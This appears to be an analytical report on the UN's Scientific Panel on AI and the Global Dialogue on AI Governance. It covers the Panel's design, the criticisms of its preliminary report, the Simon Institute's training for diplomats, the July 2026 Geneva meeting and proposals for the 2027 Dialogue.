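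Counting the company employees on a panel also misses a good deal of industry's influence. Industry funds much of AI research, which steers it towards commercial uses and away from AI's effects on society, and a panel with no company employees would still read that research. The March 2025 draft required experts to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, which can reveal research grants and consulting fees as well as jobs. But outsiders can use these disclosures only if someone publishes them.

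### What the Panel covers and how often it reports

Pouget and colleagues wanted the UN report to cover the benefits of AI as well as its risks. The British-led report covered only risks from general-purpose systems. It left out facial recognition and recommendation algorithms that already affect millions of people, and Ireland's representative objected that its tone was too negative. A narrow report would frustrate countries that care more about building an AI industry, including China and France. A broad one would give governments more to argue about, which is another reason the UN report would have needed several years.

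The Oxford design covered similar topics on a much shorter schedule. Its working groups would deal with capabilities and risks, effects on the economy and society, access to AI, and sustainable development. Each would publish every six months, with extra reports on urgent topics. The expert committee would combine their findings into an annual report timed for the Dialogue. To save time, the groups would set out all credible positions on a disputed question instead of trying to settle it.

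The resolution gave the Panel the broad scope and the annual deadline. The Panel assesses the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI by reviewing existing research rather than conducting its own. Between reports, it can also publish thematic briefs, which go through less scientific scrutiny. Combining a broad scope with annual reports was an easy compromise for member states, because the scope covers every country's concerns and nobody has to wait seven years for a report. The burden of producing the reports falls on the Panel's 40 members, who also have other jobs.

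An annual report is most useful if readers can compare one year with the next. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who led research for the Advisory Body, made this point in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025). One database already listed 1,600 AI risks, so the Panel would need a fixed method for measuring them, or nobody could tell whether policies were working. She expected it to begin with a global assessment, as the IPCC does. Later it could add national assessments, either from an outside observatory or from governments that assess themselves, as they do for nuclear safety and epidemics. Self-assessment is cheap and draws on local knowledge, but the quality varies and reports arrive late. The shared standards for reporting AI incidents that the Institute proposed in 2023 would have given such assessments more reliable data.

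### The preliminary report and its critics

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The preliminary report covers a wide range of subjects, including the economy, security, the environment, human rights, culture and child safety, and warns that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do. At the launch, the Secretary-General told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

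So the design worked on speed and breadth. The criticism was mainly about independence. A week after the launch, Tucker and colleagues, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, argued that the report had not established it. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had sat on the Advisory Body that recommended the Panel, so the criticism did not come from hostility to the idea of a panel.

Their strongest point is that the Panel does not explain how it corrects for its reliance on evidence from AI developers. The Panel warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet its claims about what AI can do rest heavily on material from developers and organisations close to them, such as benchmark scores and estimates of how fast the length of tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling. The 2024 paper predicted this problem, which a body that only reviews existing research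 can hardly avoid. None of the proposed rules on membership would have solved it, because scientists with no ties to industry would have had the same benchmarks to work from. The Panel can still state who produced each piece of evidence and how much weight it deserves.

They also object that the report smooths over the disagreements the Panel is supposed to document. It presents a broad consensus and adds that "no member endorses every point". The paper Cleeland co-signed carries almost the same disclaimer. That does little harm in a think tank paper, but a government reading the Panel's report needs to know which findings are disputed and why. The Oxford proposal would probably have worked better here, since it made including all credible positions a norm.

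The third complaint was about funding. The report lists its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, but it does not give amounts, conditions or declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues say that this is not evidence of capture. Other bodies show that more openness is possible. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee to review them. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Such ties can exist without wrongdoing, but published declarations would have let readers judge them from the start.

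The critics also thought the report gave too much space to advanced AI and catastrophic risk and too little to the harms of systems already in use, without explaining how the Panel had ranked its topics. They thought it undervalued existing law, such as the EU's AI Act and China's binding rules, and so might encourage governments to act by decree. Their example is the American order in June that made Anthropic disable two models worldwide for 18 days. The order came before the report, so it illustrates the danger but was not caused by the report. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected to how the report treats responsibility, but praised a line that traces harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

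Neither Cleeland nor the Institute appears to have published an assessment of the preliminary report. The emphasis on advanced AI troubled the Umeå group, but it is close to what the Institute had wanted, a quick consensus on new capabilities and risks. The 2024 paper had proposed a separate report on that subject, partly so that it would not compete for space with other topics.

The Panel can fix some of these problems itself because the resolution lets it write its own rules. Tucker and colleagues want it to publish its method for weighing evidence and reaching conclusions, keep a public record of its deliberations, and present competing views, stating clearly how strong the evidence is for each. Their other proposals include a standing committee on conflicts of interest, pooled funding that ties no donor to a particular report, and a barrier between the scientific work and the office that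 houses the secretariat. These depend on the UN Secretariat and on agreement among member states, which could not agree on the rules of procedure in 2025.

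## The Global Dialogue and the participation of developing countries

Most countries have no national among the Panel's 40 members, but every government can join the Dialogue, along with companies, universities and civil society groups. The Dialogue is also the first practical test of the case for involving developing countries in AI governance.

### What the Dialogue can and cannot do

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created both bodies, describes the Dialogue as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing experience. Its stated aims are to help AI contribute to development and to close digital divides between and within countries. Member states listed seven subjects for it: safe and trustworthy systems, capacity gaps, AI's wider social and economic implications, the compatibility of governance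 approaches, human rights, transparency and human oversight, and open-source software, data and models.

The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternately in Geneva and New York, alongside another UN meeting. The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, who choose the main topics and write a summary. The Panel presents its annual report, but governments don't have to respond to it. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue are also tasked with getting governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These will inform a review of the Compact during the Assembly session that starts in September 2027. Member states may then decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue should continue.

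The Dialogue cannot make rules, inspect companies or penalise anyone, and military AI is outside its scope. It has no dedicated budget. The UN supplies a secretariat from existing resources, and states, companies and foundations may contribute voluntarily, for example to pay the travel costs of delegates from developing countries.

Governments disagreed about how much non-governmental participants should be involved in the Dialogue. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) describes how one draft of the resolution opened the whole Dialogue to them and the next confined them to a single plenary segment. The G77, the main bloc of developing countries, and China still rejected the later draft. They wanted member states to have primacy, and more support for developing countries in shaping their own AI policies. The adopted resolution provides for a plenary open to all, with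 a high-level segment for governments. In these talks, "inclusion" could therefore mean either more power for the governments of developing countries or more access for groups that those governments don't control.

### The Institute's case for including every state

According to Digital Watch, the Institute made recommendations on the design of the Dialogue during 2025, but neither their content nor any statement by Cleeland on the subject has come to light. Two unsigned Institute texts hint at its views. According to Schmidt's summary, the Institute had wanted the Compact to specify where states would make decisions about AI, which a forum for exchanging views does not settle. In the invitation to its San Francisco event, the Institute also hoped that the Panel would support evidence-based dialogue between countries, so it presumably wanted a close link between the Panel and the Dialogue.

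In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), the Center on International Cooperation, a think tank at New York University, wanted the first two Dialogues to produce, among other things, a declaration on information integrity, a framework for access to AI and a mechanism to make national regulations compatible. It warned against spending the first meeting on two days of "scripted national statements".

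In its 2023 submission, the Simon Institute argued that every state should be included because AI will affect everyone and everyone should therefore have a say. This is a claim about what people are entitled to, so it holds even if wider participation slows the writing of rules or does not improve them. The Institute's later point about the Global South's role in the supply chain supports the same claim. Under her own name, Cleeland comes closest to making this claim in her 2011 article, where she observes that poor countries are often more susceptible to risks and less able to respond. But she does not argue that they should help govern those risks.

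The Institute has offered less on the empirical question of whether rules work better when more countries help write them. Its best argument comes from its proposal for sharing reports of AI incidents. Failures in poorer countries often go unreported, so a system that covers only rich countries will miss some of them. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, makes a similar case in an interview for *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). She would let national governments handle what they can themselves and have the UN concentrate on problems that cross borders, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them.

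Advocates of common rules also point to civil aviation. Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* recounts how governments founded a UN agency, ICAO, in 1944 that replaced a patchwork of national rules with a single framework, and how accident rates later fell dramatically. The example is encouraging, but aircraft and navigation also improved enormously, so the rules alone don't explain the decline. States also had more leverage over airlines than most of them have over AI developers, because an airline needs a country's permission to land there. A small country can block a chatbot, but the lost business may matter little to the company.

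### Training for diplomats

Delegates gain little from joining discussions if they cannot follow the technical arguments, so the Institute offers training. On 6 and 7 February 2024, Cleeland and Stauffer taught a course on AI governance for UN missions in New York. The Institute ran it with Costa Rica's mission and the UN's training institute, and more than 60 people from dozens of countries attended, according to UNITAR (2024).

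The course was meant to prepare delegates for the negotiations on the Compact. Cleeland and Stauffer began with a technical introduction to AI, then covered its risks and opportunities and led exercises in which participants built scenarios of how the UN could influence AI governance. Another session compared approaches to governing AI, on the view that such a diverse technology needs more than one. The guests were Lewis Ho, a governance specialist at Google DeepMind, and an adviser from the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy.

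The course also shows that Cleeland was working with the Institute nine months before the earliest date her biography supports. She was therefore working with it when it replied to the zero draft in April 2024, though this doesn't prove that she helped write the reply.

Digital Watch credits the rest of the programme to the Institute without naming trainers. The Institute gave missions in Geneva a three-part series of briefings and offered those in New York courses in English and French. It has also given live demonstrations of AI systems, briefings on subjects such as the governance of computing power, and workshops for the negotiations on the Panel and the Dialogue. The French courses are sensible because many African diplomats work in French. Demonstrations are useful because AI changes so fast that a delegate who last tried it a year ago may have a badly outdated idea of what it can do.

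The only known attendance figure for the training is 60 participants, in February 2024, and no evaluation of it is known. Its effect would be hard to measure because diplomats change posts every few years and usually take their instructions from their capitals. Costa Rica co-hosted the course, and Costa Rica and Spain later led the 2025 negotiations. This is weak evidence that the training had an effect, since a government that offers to host a course on AI governance is probably already interested in the subject.

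Training also gives the trainer some influence. The Institute worries about a future loss of control over AI, and a mission without its own specialist may adopt the Institute's priorities. This is a reason for delegates to take courses from several organisations, including some that focus more on jobs, surveillance or access.

### Power, absence and seats for show

A few weeks after member states created the two bodies, the London think tank Chatham House judged them "mostly powerless" in *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025). It cited the rivalry between the United States and China, the lack of any means of enforcement, and uncertain funding, which might come partly from technology firms. It also doubted that the bodies could keep up with the technology or broker cooperation in a sudden AI crisis. Still, it thought they could establish new norms, which can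 be powerful without being binding.

Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's technology agency, was blunter. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported from Geneva, in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, that Lamanauskas considers binding global rules essentially unachievable in the present political climate. That leaves national rules that apply far beyond their own borders and company policies that reach users everywhere. If he is right, it's unfair to compare the Dialogue with a treaty that nobody can get. But this does not answer critics such as Kerry, who would put the effort into smaller groups of willing countries.

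The most powerful players can also stay away. The digital rights lawyer Nighat Dad told Stokel-Walker that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and with the few governments that host them. Oweke complains that companies keep asking governments to work together on safety but have not shown up "in any meaningful ways" when the UN discusses it.

Companies did join a different body that summer, the ITU's AI for Good Global Commission. It first met on 8 July, and its members include heads of state and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic. It has no regulatory power and no members from civil society or universities. So companies are willing to take part in UN bodies, at least when they get their own seats and face no new obligations.

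In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies backed a slower pace of development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman was due to brief the Security Council. Oweke expects the companies to engage more with the UN as a result, but he does not expect material change at the UN in the short run. A larger UN role would require the American government's support, and he calls winning it "an extremely uphill task".

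Even countries that take part may gain little. At the ITU's summit in Geneva, someone asked Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, how the UN could give the Global South more than "a performative seat at the table". She replied that agreement among 193 states is almost impossible and that nobody could build the UN again today. That is a good reason to keep the UN, but she didn't explain how a poor country would get any power over the rules for AI.

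Technical standards may offer developing countries a better route to influence. Stokel-Walker describes Chinese institutions leading work, away from the main stage, on how to test foundation models and on standards for robots and other AI with a physical body. Whoever writes the tests has a large say in what counts as safe. A developing country might therefore gain more influence by sending two engineers to a standards committee every year than by sending a minister to a plenary. Standards work also fits the Institute's 2023 request for international safety standards better than a general debate does.

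### The Geneva meeting of July 2026

Over 3,000 people came to the first Dialogue. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, 163 countries sent delegations, including more than 60 ministers, and more than 1,000 other organisations took part. At least 30 of the UN's 193 members sent no delegation, but turnout was still far higher than at any G7 meeting. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, had spent six months on consultations and received over 1,500 written submissions.

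According to the schedule in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Panel had an hour to present its preliminary report and governments had two hours for their high-level segment. Themed sessions followed on AI's opportunities and implications, the divide between countries, safety, and human rights. The first two ran at the same time, so a country with a single delegate had to choose between them. The final plenary, the "Dialogue of Dialogues", was about how the many existing AI governance initiatives could complement one another.

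Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the Secretary-General, António Guterres, used the opening session to propose a pledge on child safety and call for guaranteed access to AI for developing countries. He also asked for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030 and renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons, a subject the resolution excludes from the Dialogue.

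In the consultations, governments ranked capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This is a problem for the Institute, which wants all countries to take part but also wants more attention to the risks of advanced AI. The more say governments have, the more the agenda may move towards training, computing power and access. Anyone who believes that affected countries are entitled to a say has to accept that they may set different priorities. The Institute's 2024 idea of treating narrow and advanced AI separately was one attempt to reconcile its two aims.

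The only formal product was the co-chairs' 18-page summary, which came out on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the summary's four areas of emerging agreement: AI holds promise if its risks are weighed and countries build capacity as well as access; divides in computing power, data and skills persist and need investment; human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout the life of an AI system; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Hardly any government would dispute these statements, and none of them commits anyone to anything. IT-Online reported that Estonia's Rein Tammsaar had hoped beforehand for AI's "San Francisco moment", apparently a reference to the 1945 conference that produced the UN Charter, but the meeting fell far short of that.

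Participants in a later discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise viewed the meeting more favourably. Several were optimistic, and more than one considered it the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape the direction of AI governance. Others found the talks too abstract. Civil society groups also complained about access. At an event described by the Global Network Initiative, a coalition that works on human rights and technology, several said they had no chance to engage, and participants wanted to know how the organisers chose contributors and used their submissions.

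The United States took part only at working level. Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, spoke about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. The US government was putting more effort into its own groupings, such as Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. At a Pax Silica summit in late June, 34 other countries had joined the United States in a pro-growth statement on AI. Less than two weeks after the Dialogue, China hosted a conference in Shanghai where 29 countries signed an agreement to establish another alternative, a World AI Cooperation Organization.

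Neither power boycotted the UN, but both were building institutions where they would have much more control. Smaller countries can join several of these at once. El Salvador joined Pax Silica days before it co-chaired the Dialogue. Costa Rica, whose technology minister co-led the safety session in Geneva, also joined. For governments like these, the UN may be one option among several, useful mainly because it doesn't require them to side with either power.

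### Proposals for the second Dialogue

South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will co-chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to EconoTimes' *South Korean Envoy Named Co-Chair of 2027 U.N. AI Governance Dialogue* (2026). It will be harder than the first because governments have to agree on the common understandings, whereas the Geneva co-chairs wrote their summary themselves. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) identifies the main difficulty as universal membership, which gives the process its legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum every government will accept.

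The most detailed proposals come from Costa Rica's minister Paula Bogantes Zamora and Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, who led the safety session together. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they ask for a formal channel to bring the Panel's evidence into the negotiations before May. They also want a common safety baseline, built from existing frameworks such as the OECD's principles and ISO's standards, and joint trials in which a few countries test AI under their different regulatory systems. A trust fund like the IPCC's would pay for poorer governments, researchers and civil society groups to attend. The fund responds most directly to the worry about token participation because it would cover costs that now keep people away, though it would not give them more power once they attended.

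Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) makes a more modest case for the "Dialogue of Dialogues" approach. It argues that linking existing initiatives and agreeing on shared safety baselines cannot counter the dominance of the United States and China, but can strengthen the collective position of all other countries. This version of the effectiveness argument does not depend on the great powers' consent. A company would find it harder to ignore a common set of safety requirements from a hundred smaller markets than a hundred separate sets.

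Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) note in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that Guterres, who set up the Advisory Body and has repeatedly called for human control of AI, is stepping down after a decade in office. Governments have little time to negotiate the common understandings, and they will do so under a successor who may have other priorities.
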